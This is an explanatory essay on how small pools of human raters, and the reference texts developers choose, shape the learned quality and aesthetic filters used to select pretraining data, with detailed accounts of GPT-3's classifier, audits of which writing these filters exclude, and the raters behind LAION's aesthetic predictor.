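# How a small rater pool's preferences spread through learned data filters into foundation models

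## How a few judgments come to filter billions of items

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The data for that first training, called pretraining data, come mostly from the web, and developers discard most of what they collect. Handwritten rules remove some of the discarded material, and a learned data filter removes much of the rest. This filter is a small model that scores every page or picture and keeps the ones that score well. It often learns what counts as "good" from a few hundred volunteers or another AI model, and people disagree about how much the preferences it learns carry over into the finished foundation model.

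One well-known case began in 2022 on the chat service Discord, where volunteers typed prompts for an AI image model and rated the resulting pictures from 1 to 10. A bot stored the ratings, and its developer, JD-P, writes in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* that its purpose was to collect human feedback for steering AI-made images towards what people like. The collection grew to more than 176,000 ratings (Biderman, *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*). LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, added ratings of photographs and logos, which brought the total to around 400,000 image-rating pairs (Thoukydidis and hlky, *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*). LAION's founder then fitted a simple model to those pairs. The model ranked 2.37 billion captioned images (Schuhmann 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*), or about 6,000 for every image with a human rating. According to the same source,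 the team behind Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, trained its first version on the roughly 600 million images that scored 5 or higher.

### From a rating to a training set

Text and image filters work in much the same way. Developers collect judgments, turn items into lists of numbers, fit a scorer, choose a cut-off and train the large model on what remains.

The judgments cover a tiny sample of the pool, from a few thousand items to several hundred thousand. Schuhmann fitted LAION's first aesthetic scorer, the forerunner of the one that ranked the 2.37 billion images, to 5,000 image-rating pairs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a text filter on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half ordinary web pages. Their raw pool held 200 billion documents. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 460,000 web pages scored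 from 0 to 5.

A scorer cannot work on a picture or a page directly, so developers first convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. For images they usually use CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that places pictures and captions in one shared space. For text there are many embedding models. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) uses one that turns each document into 384 numbers. The embedding is the scorer's only input, so anything it leaves out cannot affect the score, and two items with similar embeddings will get nearly the same score even if a human would judge them very differently.

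Next comes the score itself, written s(x) for an item x. In the simplest scorer,

s(x) = w · e(x) + b

where e(x) is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Fitting the scorer means finding the weights that bring s(x) closest to the ratings in the sample. Sometimes the judgments amount to two piles, "good" and "ordinary", with no numbers attached. Developers then squeeze the same sum into the range from 0 to 1, and s(x) estimates how likely x is to belong in the good pile.

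The filter keeps an item x when its score s(x) is at least the threshold t. The keep rate k is the share of the pool that gets through. Choosing either t or k determines the other, and developers start with either one. Li and colleagues decided to keep the top 10 percent, whereas Schuhmann picked round scores and published the subset above each. The following counts are out of the 2.37 billion images in the pool.

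| Threshold | Images kept | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the threshold by one point on the ten-point scale, from 5 to 6, removes 98 of every 100 images that had passed. A strict threshold can also turn a slight difference in average score between two groups into a large difference in how many of each pass.

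Some developers don't use a single cutoff score. When filtering data for GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues kept some low-scoring pages at random (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI sorted web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then mixed a training set from the resulting 480 bins. In both schemes, an item's chance of being included still depends on its score.

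The last step is to train the model on only the data that the filter kept. If the pool holds D tokens (words or pieces of words) and the keep rate is k, about k × D tokens remain for training.

Developers have an incentive to use small filters because a filter has to score every item in the pool, including the ones it rejects. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, reports the speeds of two classifiers. The better one, a BERT model (a mid-sized neural network for reading text), processed about 96.5 documents a second. The developers used its decisions to train a much simpler fastText classifier, which looks at little more than which words occur and processed about 8,880 documents a second. At those rates, a single worker would need about 66 years to process 200 billion documents with BERT, and under nine months with fastText.

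Spreading the work over many processors finishes it sooner but doesn't reduce the total computation. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100 GPU hours to score 15 trillion tokens with a small scorer on top of an embedding model. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) used about 2,300 GPU hours to score 322 million rows with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the rows came from a collection that a smaller filter had already reduced. At that rate, scoring 200 billion documents would take roughly 1.4 million GPU hours. The extra computation doesn't reliably produce a better filter, either. When Li and colleagues compared methods, a fastText classifier produced better training data than prompting a language model about each document.

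### Why developers filter at all

Raw web data is worse than most people would guess. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, the non-profit archive from which most open training sets come, held around 250 billion pages. A good part of that is menu text, error messages and gibberish. When the builders of the Pile, an earlier open dataset, counted sequences of thirteen tokens, the most common were repeated characters, such as a row of dashes that appeared 11 million times.

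Rules can catch dashes, but they do much less well against gambling pages, advertising and text written for search engines, all of which can be grammatical. The Turkish developers built their classifier because nothing else removed this material. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that handwritten rules are transparent and need few resources but capture only the surface of a document.

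Limited training budgets also make selection necessary. Li and colleagues had a pool of 240 trillion tokens and trained their largest model on 2.6 trillion, equal to about 1 percent of the pool. Someone has to decide how to select the training data. Random sampling is one option, but it would fill much of the budget with junk.

Filtered data also gives better benchmark results. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each, one on their general web collection and one on the part that a filter had rated educational. The filtered data raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, which has school science questions. Li and colleagues' best filter raised the average score over 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result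 scores 100. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the share of data kept and found that accuracy on the easier ARC questions mostly rose as the filter grew stricter, but when the filter used a mathematical set as its model of quality, accuracy dipped once the filter became too strict.

Only some filters produce these gains. In the same comparison by Li and colleagues, keeping the pages that other pages link to most lowered the average to 26.1, below the result with no quality filter. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports German evidence in which a model did worst when trained on the rejected data and considerably better when trained on the data that passed. But that gain came from simple pattern rules and word lists, so it supports removing junk but offers little evidence about whether a learned scorer should do it.

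In 2024 Albalak and colleagues still called it an open question whether quality filters help, and pointed to RefinedWeb and Dolma, two respected datasets built without them. Practice has since shifted toward using such filters. Penedo, who led RefinedWeb, went on to build the educational filter just described, and the third version of Dolma, which is used to train Olmo 3, has a quality classifier. The benchmark evidence for a well-chosen filter now looks strong. It is harder to justify calling what the filter selects "quality", because Albalak and colleagues note that the term has no settled definition for pretraining data, and Penedo and colleagues concede that they could test their datasets only on academic benchmarks. A filter that favours pages resembling school lessons ought to help a model with school examinations, but that would not show whether it helps with everything else people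 ask of the model.

### Where the judgments come from

The rater pool, meaning whoever supplies the judgments that a filter learns to imitate, takes four forms in practice.

Direct human rating is the most transparent method. The Discord volunteers saw one picture, answered one question about it and knew that someone was collecting their answers to train a model.

Most of the photographs in LAION's rating data came from dpchallenge.com, where members vote on entries in photography contests. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that those votes measured how good a photograph was for the theme of its contest. The voters never judged what the filter would later score in billions of unrelated images, and they did not agree to this use of their votes.

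To build a filter from a reference set, developers choose a body of text they trust, label all of it "high quality", and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. Brown and colleagues used Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, an earlier OpenAI collection of web pages. Nobody scores individual items. The human judgment is in choosing the reference text, which a few developers can do in an afternoon.

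In the newest arrangement, a language model rates pages by following a written prompt. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and told it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a similar method in which a language model with a handwritten prompt labels several hundred thousand documents, and a classifier trained on those labels sorts the whole corpus into tiers. The rater pool in these cases is one AI model plus whoever wrote the prompt, and it is hard to tell how much each shapes the resulting preferences.

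Real filters mix these sources. WebText consists of pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least three points from other users, so the developers who chose it were also relying on Reddit users' votes. Li and colleagues' filter drew its good examples from a set of instructions and answers and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Xu and colleagues sort text filters by whether they take quality from a reference signal or from a language model, but this does not show whether a person ever judged any of the items.

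### Three claims that need separate evidence

The conclusion that a few people's taste shapes what AI models produce depends on three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Developers can easily test whether a filter imitates its raters by holding back some of the judgments and checking whether the scorer predicts them. Penedo and colleagues got an F1 score of 82 percent at their threshold (F1 combines the share of the filter's picks that are correct with the share of the correct pages it finds). In the Turkish case, BERT matched the language model's exact score 70.7 percent of the time. The fastText model that did the filtering was in turn a copy of BERT, and agreed with it on 94.4 percent of documents. Even a classifier that separates its reference set from ordinary web text well may not select text that resembles the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues found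 that models trained on strictly filtered data were sometimes worse at predicting the reference set than a model trained on the unfiltered pool, because this kind of classifier also gives higher scores to text that is less like ordinary web text.

A different claim is that the filter excludes some groups or styles more than others. An auditor can check this by comparing pass rates, the share of each group's items that the filter keeps. Suppose one dialect makes up 2 percent of a pool and 5 percent of its pages pass, while 10 percent of all other pages do. The dialect's share of the filtered data falls to about 1 percent. Exclusion amplification occurs when a filter removes items from an already rare group at a higher rate than items from common groups. This can happen without any rater intending it, because the embedding may handle the dialect badly or people who write in it may favour topics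 that score low. Some filters that use no human ratings also exclude groups unevenly.

The last claim, that the trained model inherits the preference, is by far the hardest to establish. The clean test is to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare what they produce. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to compare ways of preparing data, and judged them by benchmark accuracy. This took an estimated 80,000 H100 hours, more than ten times what it took to score their whole collection. The filter is also only one influence on the finished model. A page that fails it may closely resemble text in the books or encyclopaedias that developers add separately, and later rounds of training can change a model's style. *LAION-5B* (2022) lists three subsets used to train Stable Diffusion, only one of which LAION chose by predicted beauty. Auditing a dataset takes little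 more than the scores and some way of telling the groups apart, so evidence of uneven exclusion is much easier to get than evidence of its effect on a model.

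## GPT-3's quality classifier and the writing it ranks low

Much of what researchers know about how text filters exclude some kinds of writing more than others comes from audits of a filter that OpenAI built in 2020 for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Other developers soon adapted the design. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists similar filters used for the Pile, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA, each with a somewhat different reference set.

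### A classifier and a weighted lottery

The filter is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is cruder than an embedding, recording how often each word appears on a page but not the order of the words. The score s estimates the probability that a page with these words came from the reference set of WebText, Wikipedia and books rather than from unfiltered Common Crawl.

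Instead of setting a threshold, OpenAI ran a lottery in which a higher score bought better odds. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the developers drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and now and then a large one. They kept the page if the draw exceeded 1 − s. They set the distribution's shape, α, to 9. In the software they used, draws start at zero, and the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)^9. Putting 1 − s in place of x gives

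P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)^9

The filter has a 1 in 512 chance (about 0.2 percent) of keeping a page with a score of 0. The chance rises to about 2.6 percent at a score of 0.5 and about 42 percent at 0.9. Only a page with a perfect score is certain to be kept.

In practice, this random selection keeps few low-scoring pages. When Lucy and colleagues ran a replica of the classifier on pages from ten million websites, nine pages in ten scored below about 0.19. The rule keeps fewer than 1 in 200 pages with scores that low. OpenAI's own filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

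OpenAI also trained GPT-3 directly on the reference texts. Over 300 billion tokens, training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and an expanded WebText 2.9 times, but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. This kind of writing reached GPT-3 both directly and through the filter, so it is hard to say how much the filter alone contributed.

### Whose votes they were

OpenAI had built WebText for GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. The dataset drew on Reddit posts up to December 2017 and left out Wikipedia articles and non-English pages, according to *WebText Background*, the documentation of OpenWebText2, an open reconstruction. The notes in OpenAI's *gpt 2* code repository describe the three-point minimum for links as a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny". Reddit users were voting on whether a link deserved attention in a particular forum,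 not on whether the page was well written, accurate or suitable for training a language model.

Reddit does not show who cast which vote, so the best evidence about the voters is a profile of the site's users. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites 2016 figures showing that 71 percent of users were male, 59 percent were between 18 and 29, and 43 percent called themselves liberal and 19 percent conservative. Users who vote may differ from those who only read.

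The classifier had access only to the text of the linked pages, not to the votes, and professionals wrote most of that text. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of web domains supplied 75 percent of the documents in OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText. The largest contributors were the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. Reddit users chose the links, but the style the classifier learned from this part of the reference set was largely that of British and American newsrooms.

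### A test on high school newspapers

An auditor needs text from known places to find out whose writing a filter ranks low, but web pages seldom record where their authors live. Gururangan and colleagues so used the websites of American high school newspapers. The genre is much the same across schools, but the surrounding areas differ in wealth, education and population density, all of which the census measures.

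OpenAI had not released its classifier, so "Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" rebuilt it from the published description. The training data contained 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a books collection as good examples, and 240 million words of Common Crawl as the contrast. The replica classified held-out text correctly 91.7 percent of the time. The study then used it to score 910,000 articles published by 1,410 schools between 2010 and 2019.

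An article's topic strongly affected its score. Gururangan and colleagues fitted a regression to 10,000 opinion articles to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The effects below are in points on a 100-point version of the score, and those for topics are relative to articles about food and restaurants.

| Feature of the article | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Trump and the presidential election | +34.6 |
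| Sports | +24.6 |
| People, women and media | +19.7 |
| Music | +11.3 |
| Film | +6.2 |
| School and college | −3.7 |
| Christmas, dress and holidays | −5.6 |
| Contains "I", "we", "you" or similar | −5.4 |
| Twice as many words | +8.8 |

OpenAI's random selection step would magnify these gaps. Suppose an article about food scores 0.5 and a similar one about the election scores 0.85. OpenAI would keep the food article 2.6 percent of the time and the election article about 28 percent of the time, or eleven times as often. Writing in the first person has a much smaller effect, but from the same starting point it would still cut an article's chance of being kept by about a quarter.

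The effects of place are smaller. Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared them with local statistics. An increase of 1 point was associated with a doubling of median home values, a fourfold increase in the number of students, a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree, or a rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the county's population. With the other factors held constant, public schools scored 1.5 points above private ones, so the scores do not simply track privilege.

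These effects add up when a school has several advantages. A large school might be in a wholly urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees. A second school might be a quarter of the size, in a county that is 80 percent rural, where 15 percent of adults have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. Based on the coefficients, the first school's articles would score about 11 points higher. If they scored 0.5, the lottery would keep them nearly twice as often as the second school's.

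Wealth's contribution to this gap is uncertain. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school, home values were no longer statistically significant, and the shares of Black and Hispanic students showed no significant effect. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, it had a strong negative effect, and both home values and rural population lost significance. Wealth, education, city life and voting patterns are too closely correlated for this sample to separate their effects cleanly. The main regression also explains only 14 percent of the variation in schools' average scores.

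Gururangan and colleagues describe other limits of the sample. It covers only schools that used one website template and kept an archive online. It probably misses the poorest schools, which may have no site, and the richest, which may have their own platforms. They suspect that adding both would extend the trend, but did not test this. Teachers may have edited some articles, and a postcode describes a neighbourhood, not the individual student. Student journalism may also be a poor guide to how the filter treats other kinds of text.

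### Quality by other standards

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with three other measures of quality and found little agreement. They did this to test whether student writing from wealthier, better-educated places scores higher simply because it is better.

"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" tested whether the classifier favors accurate writing by comparing its scores for about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The scores of the two groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Both kinds of outlet write in news style, and the classifier relies on word counts, which contain very little information about whether a story is true.

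The second measure was the grades on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Higher-graded essays scored slightly higher on the filter (a correlation of 0.12), but the essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored almost 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Writers tend to use personal experience to answer the travel question, which fits the filter's lower scores for first-person writing in the school newspapers.

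Gururangan and colleagues used Pulitzer Prize-winning books to test for literary merit. The classifier scored the non-fiction and novels highly but put the poetry and plays below fan fiction. As they point out, Pulitzer juries have their own biases, and so do fact-checkers and examiners. Even so, ranking fan fiction above prize-winning drama shows that the classifier measures resemblance to a genre.

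These tests don't show how well the filter separates readable prose from spam, menus and broken text, which is mainly what OpenAI needed it to do, because school articles, exam essays and Pulitzer winners are all readable prose. The filter may do that job well and still rank readable prose in a way that has little to do with merit. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable, but they ask developers to say what they selected for and why, and to run a set of checks on what each filter excludes.

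### Ten filters on ten million websites

High school newspapers are a very small part of the web, and Lucy and colleagues tested a wider range of sites. They searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl for sites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. They used each about page to learn how the site's owners described themselves, then ran the filters on another page picked at random from the same site.

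Software sorted the sites into 50 topics and separated 2.6 million individuals from 7.7 million organisations. It also identified the roles people gave themselves, such as "designer" or "mother", and matched place names to countries. Manual checks suggested the country label was right for about 91 percent of sites.

Five of the ten filters score quality with a model. Four of these are classifiers that follow GPT-3's recipe, with the same contrast text and different reference sets. The fifth uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and keeps pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts well. A sixth filter is a set of handwritten rules from Gopher, a DeepMind model, covering features such as length and repetition. The remaining four detect English.

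Lucy and colleagues tried two cut-offs. The first removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and the second kept only the highest-scoring tenth. The table shows the topic and role that each filter removed most often under the first cut-off. Tied scores changed the cut-off for two of the language detectors, and Gopher's rules have their own cut-offs.

| Filter | All pages removed | Topic removed most | Role removed most |
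|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 type: Wikipedia, Reddit links, books | 10% | Homes, 21% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit links only | 10% | Real estate, 20% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | 10% | Blogs, 21% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia only | 10% | Cleaning services, 22% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 10% | Women's fashion, 24% | Jewelry designer, 17% |
| Gopher rules | about 28% | Women's fashion, 47% | Jewelry designer, 42% |
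| fastText (English) | 10% | Women's fashion, 21% | Lighting designer, 19% |
| CLD2 (English) | 5% | Industrial equipment, 13% | Laureate, 13% |
| CLD3 (English) | 10% | Women's fashion, 19% | Lighting designer, 24% |
| langdetect (English) | 9% | Online shops, 11% | Production designer, 11% |

Some of these removals look reasonable. Low-scoring shop pages often had only product names and specifications as text, with the rest of their content in pictures. The filter removed artists' and designers' pages for a similar reason, since a page made of images has little text to score.

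The strict cut-off is closer to how GPT-3's data was filtered, because OpenAI's randomized selection rejected nearly every page outside the top tenth. At that cut-off, the replica classifier kept 38 percent of pages from news correspondents' sites, 37 percent from game developers' and 34 percent from historians'.

The four classifiers are a useful experiment because they differ only in their reference sets. With Reddit links alone, the classifier kept 43 percent of pages from game developers, 35 percent from data scientists and 34 percent from software engineers. With Wikipedia alone, the highest-ranked roles were laureates, sopranos, conductors and composers. This is strong evidence that whoever supplies the examples shapes what the filter keeps. The Reddit results also look like what a site used mostly by young men would link to, though Lucy and colleagues did not study the voters.

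A filter's rankings also depend on its method. The Wikipedia classifier and the perplexity filter both learned from Wikipedia, yet their rankings of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter's rankings were much closer to those of fastText, a language detector (0.86). Two developers could start from the same trusted text and end up with quite different training data because they chose different methods.

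Lucy and colleagues also examined social status. Sites from less prestigious occupations got slightly lower scores from all five quality models, while pay was related to scores only for the perplexity filter and the Gopher rules. The researchers had expected organisations to score above individuals because they have professional editors, but every filter scored individuals higher. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. The GPT-3 replica ranked 16 percent of personal blggs' pages in the top tenth and another 16 percent in the bottom tenth, so the penalty for personal writing in the school newspapers does not apply to blogs in general.

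Pages from Asia tended to score low. Gopher's rules removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia and 26 percent from Northern Europe, and the language detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an Eastern Asian page as a Northern European one. This is partly because 29 percent of Eastern Asian sites were classed under industrial equipment, a topic that scores badly. After Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still got the lowest scores from all four language detectors. These detectors are less reliable on pages with unfamiliar names of people, places and products, and on pages that include a translation alongside the English. For the quality classifiers, topic generally mattered more than region. A country's wealth had no clear effect on any of the filters.

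These figures probably understate what language detection removes, because every page in the study had already passed one English detector at a low threshold. Developers also combine several filters, whereas Lucy and colleagues tested them one at a time. Exclusion is not always a loss for site owners, since some would rather keep their work out of AI training.

### African American English

*AboutMe* deliberately left out race, which people seldom state on their websites and which software guesses badly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied race through dialect. They searched 12 open training collections for African American English (which they call African American Language), a variety with its own consistent grammar.

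"Data Caricatures" reports that African American Language's share of documents ranged from 0.007 percent in RedPajama to 0.18 percent in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered. The paper treats FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb that Penedo and colleagues built, as a separate baseline. The share there was 0.0009 percent, about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb.

Even these numbers are probably too high. Deas and colleagues identified the dialect with an older classifier trained on tweets, then asked three native speakers to check 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4, a widely used web collection. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts the classifier had given a probability between 50 and 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of those it had given 90 percent or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The speakers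 thought 51 percent of the C4 texts with such features were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of African American and White mainstream texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave the African American texts lower scores on average. The filters included copies of those used for the Pile and PaLM, the educational scorer, and Li and colleagues' DataComp-LM classifier.

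Two problems with the sample weaken that result. The experiment used texts that the dialect classifier rated at 80 percent or higher, but when the native speakers checked C4 texts in that range, they found dialect in fewer than a third. The African American sample may therefore contain a lot of keyword spam, which a quality filter should remove. Its texts were also about a third shorter on average, and short texts tend to score low regardless of who wrote them.

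A second experiment used cleaner material: tweets, hip hop lyrics and interview transcripts of everyday African American speech. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, but such transcripts are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that where developers get their text may matter more than how they filter it. More text would not necessarily be better, since the readers thought about a quarter of the C4 texts in the study reinforced stereotypes, though they seldom agreed on which ones.

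The clearest case of exclusion comes from C4, whose makers discarded pages using a list of banned words rather than a learned filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, reports that the list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English.

### When stricter filtering made the model worse

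These audits all examine data, whereas Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained models to test whether they keep improving as a GPT-3-style filter becomes stricter.

Gao used a classifier that separated Reddit-linked pages from Common Crawl, and OpenAI's lottery rule. Raising α makes the rule stricter. The filter discarded 41 percent of documents at α = 1 and 93 percent at α = 8. Gao collected 40 gigabytes of surviving text for each of six settings and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on it. Every model got the same amount of text, so a shortage of data could not explain a bad result.

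As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell. The best setting differed from task to task, and the strictest was best for almost none of them, although accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance or was too noisy to interpret.

Gao attributed the decline to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable when people optimize heavily for it. A mild filter removes text that is bad by almost any standard. A harsh one also removes decent pages, keeping those that most resemble the reference set. To check this, Gao measured how much of the surviving text resembled novels. The share held steady until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. If the filter had been selecting good writing in general, both shares should have grown as it removed the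 junk.

Gao estimates that OpenAI discarded about 98.7 percent of its data, a larger share than any setting in this experiment. This does not prove that the filtering hurt GPT-3, because OpenAI used a different classifier and separately added books and Wikipedia, which would have replaced some of what the filter removed. Gao also warns that the result may not carry over to other classifiers or tasks.

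Later work suggests that the damage depends on the reference set. Li and colleagues' best filter, whose reference set consisted of instructions and simple explanations, raised benchmark scores even though it was about as strict as Gao's harsher settings. Nait Saada and colleagues saw the dip under strict filtering when they used a mathematical reference set. Both findings fit Gao's explanation, which implies that a strict filter does less harm when the reference set resembles the tests.

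Classifiers that favor text resembling benchmark tests may also favor leaked copies of the tests themselves. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, compares how four quality classifiers rank benchmark questions within a large body of web text. It concludes that the DataComp-LM classifier in particular would increase the share of leaked test questions in the data it keeps. Some of the improvement that developers credit to better filtering could therefore come from models having trained on the answers.

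## Who taught the LAION aesthetic predictor what looks good

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small model that predicts how much people would like an image on a scale of 1 to 10. It learned from individual scores, unlike GPT-3's filter, which learned from pages that nobody had scored one by one, so its raters can be counted. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder and a German high school teacher, made the predictor on his own in 2022. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed how from his blog post, his code, the datasets and a ten-minute video. The video does not come up in searches, and they found it only by looking through LAION's Discord server.

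### A first version from a few thousand ratings

The method behind LAION's predictor already existed. In late 2021, a developer who posts as RiversHaveWings (2021) computed CLIP embeddings for a large set of competition photographs and fitted a linear regression to predict each photograph's average rating from its embedding. The regression gave a direction in CLIP's embedding space, and pushing an image generator's output in that direction made it look more "aesthetic".

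Schuhmann applied the same method to different ratings that Discord volunteers were giving to AI-made pictures. Schuhmann reports using 5,000 ratings, all that had been collected at the time, while a LAION project page lists 4,000, on a scale that starts at 0. The predictor's first version scored about 5.5 billion images, more than a million for every rating it was trained on.

LAION published two sets of high-scoring images from this version, one with 120 million images above 7 and one with 8 million above 8. Schuhmann describes both as limited to images with English text. That can't be right for the larger set, because LAION's own breakdown lists only about 55 million English-captioned images above 7.

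### Three sources for the second version

Schuhmann was pleased with the results and gathered more ratings from three sources for a second version. The figures below come from Taylor and colleagues.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Contest photographs | AI-made images | Logos from the web |
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
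| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Who rated | Members of dpchallenge.com | 294 volunteers | 18 volunteers |

The oldest and largest source is AVA, short for Aesthetic Visual Analysis. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected its photographs and votes from 1,447 contests on dpchallenge.com. Every photograph had at least 78 votes, and one had 549. The researchers valued the votes because the voters were hobbyists and professionals with practice in looking at photographs.

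The Simulacra ratings came from people who used the Discord bot to make pictures. The dataset's documentation, which Taylor and colleagues quote, warns that most of them probably lived in the United States and Europe and that their taste would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric", but nobody surveyed them. Some of the pictures they rated came from an early version of Stable Diffusion, so ratings of that model's output influenced which images were used to train its first full version.

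LAION-Logos is the least documented of the three. Schuhmann collected it to help the predictor judge images that contain text. Volunteers gave each logo two scores, one for how much they liked it and one for how professional it looked. In the first 100 rows of the published table, *aesthetic logo ratings*, one account rated every logo and was the only rater for 46 of them. Those rows are not a random sample, but they suggest that much of the dataset reflects one person's taste.

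The same table contains scores of −1, which nobody explains. They may mark images that a volunteer skipped or did not consider to be logos, but the published averages include them. One logo with a 7 from one volunteer and a −1 from another has an average of 3. It is unclear whether Schuhmann removed such entries before training.

Published counts for these datasets disagree, mostly because people count different things. Biderman gives 238,000 images for the whole Simulacra Aesthetic Captions collection, and 176,000 ratings. Taylor and colleagues count 146,372 images, which seem to be the ones that received a rating, since 1.2 ratings each comes to about 176,000. The figures for the logos are harder to reconcile. Schuhmann's blog post and his description of *aesthetic-logo-ratings* both give about 15,000 images, but the dataset's table has 26,700 rows. The dataset may have grown after he wrote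 the descriptions, in which case the predictor learned from fewer logos than the table above suggests.

### A linear model, chosen by eye

The scorer is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in an image's CLIP embedding, plus a constant. The copy of its code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* stacks five layers, but the steps that would normally go between them are switched off, so the five linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could.

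Training searches for the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible:

E = (1/N) × Σ (s(xᵢ) − rᵢ)²

Here N is the number of images, s(xᵢ) is the predicted score for image i, and rᵢ is the average rating people gave it.

Schuhmann trained several models of different sizes and shapes. Some of the non-linear ones predicted the raters' scores with slightly lower error, but he chose the linear model because he preferred how it ranked the images in LAION-5B. He put his own taste ahead of the raters' at this step, though the errors were close enough that the choice may not have changed the ranking much.

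Choosing the model by looking at its rankings is defensible, because the errors measured how well each model fitted contest photographs, AI pictures and logos, whereas the predictor had to rank billions of other web images. A flexible model can match its training ratings closely and still rank unfamiliar images badly. Schuhmann also published images sorted into 40 score bands, so other people could inspect the results. But he gave no criteria for preferring one ranking to another, and nobody else seems to have had a say in the choice.

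### How much fifty volunteers counted for

The error formula gives every image the same weight, however many people rated it. A photograph with 210 votes and an AI picture with one vote each supply one training label, meaning one target score for the model to match. Most Simulacra pictures had only one vote, and for those pictures one vote on Discord counted as much as about 210 votes on dpchallenge.com. AVA alone contains roughly 54 million votes, so the Simulacra ratings make up about 0.3 percent of all the votes in the three datasets, but they set 34 percent of the labels.

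Those ratings came mainly from a small core of volunteers. Taylor and colleagues found that the 50 most active gave 87.4 percent of them, which works out at around 3,100 ratings each. The other 244 volunteers gave about 90 each. If the core's ratings were spread evenly over the images, their share of all the training labels was

0.34 × 0.874 ≈ 0.30

So about 50 people set roughly 30 percent of what the predictor learned to match.

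The assumption of an even spread doesn't matter much. The 244 less active volunteers gave only about 22,000 ratings, so they can't have been the sole raters of more than 22,000 images. The core group therefore rated at least 124,000 images, or 29 percent of all the training labels. The result is a little more sensitive to how Schuhmann arranged the data. If he entered each of the 176,000 Simulacra ratings as a separate example, which is one way to read his phrase "image - rating pairs", the core group's share rises to about 34 percent.

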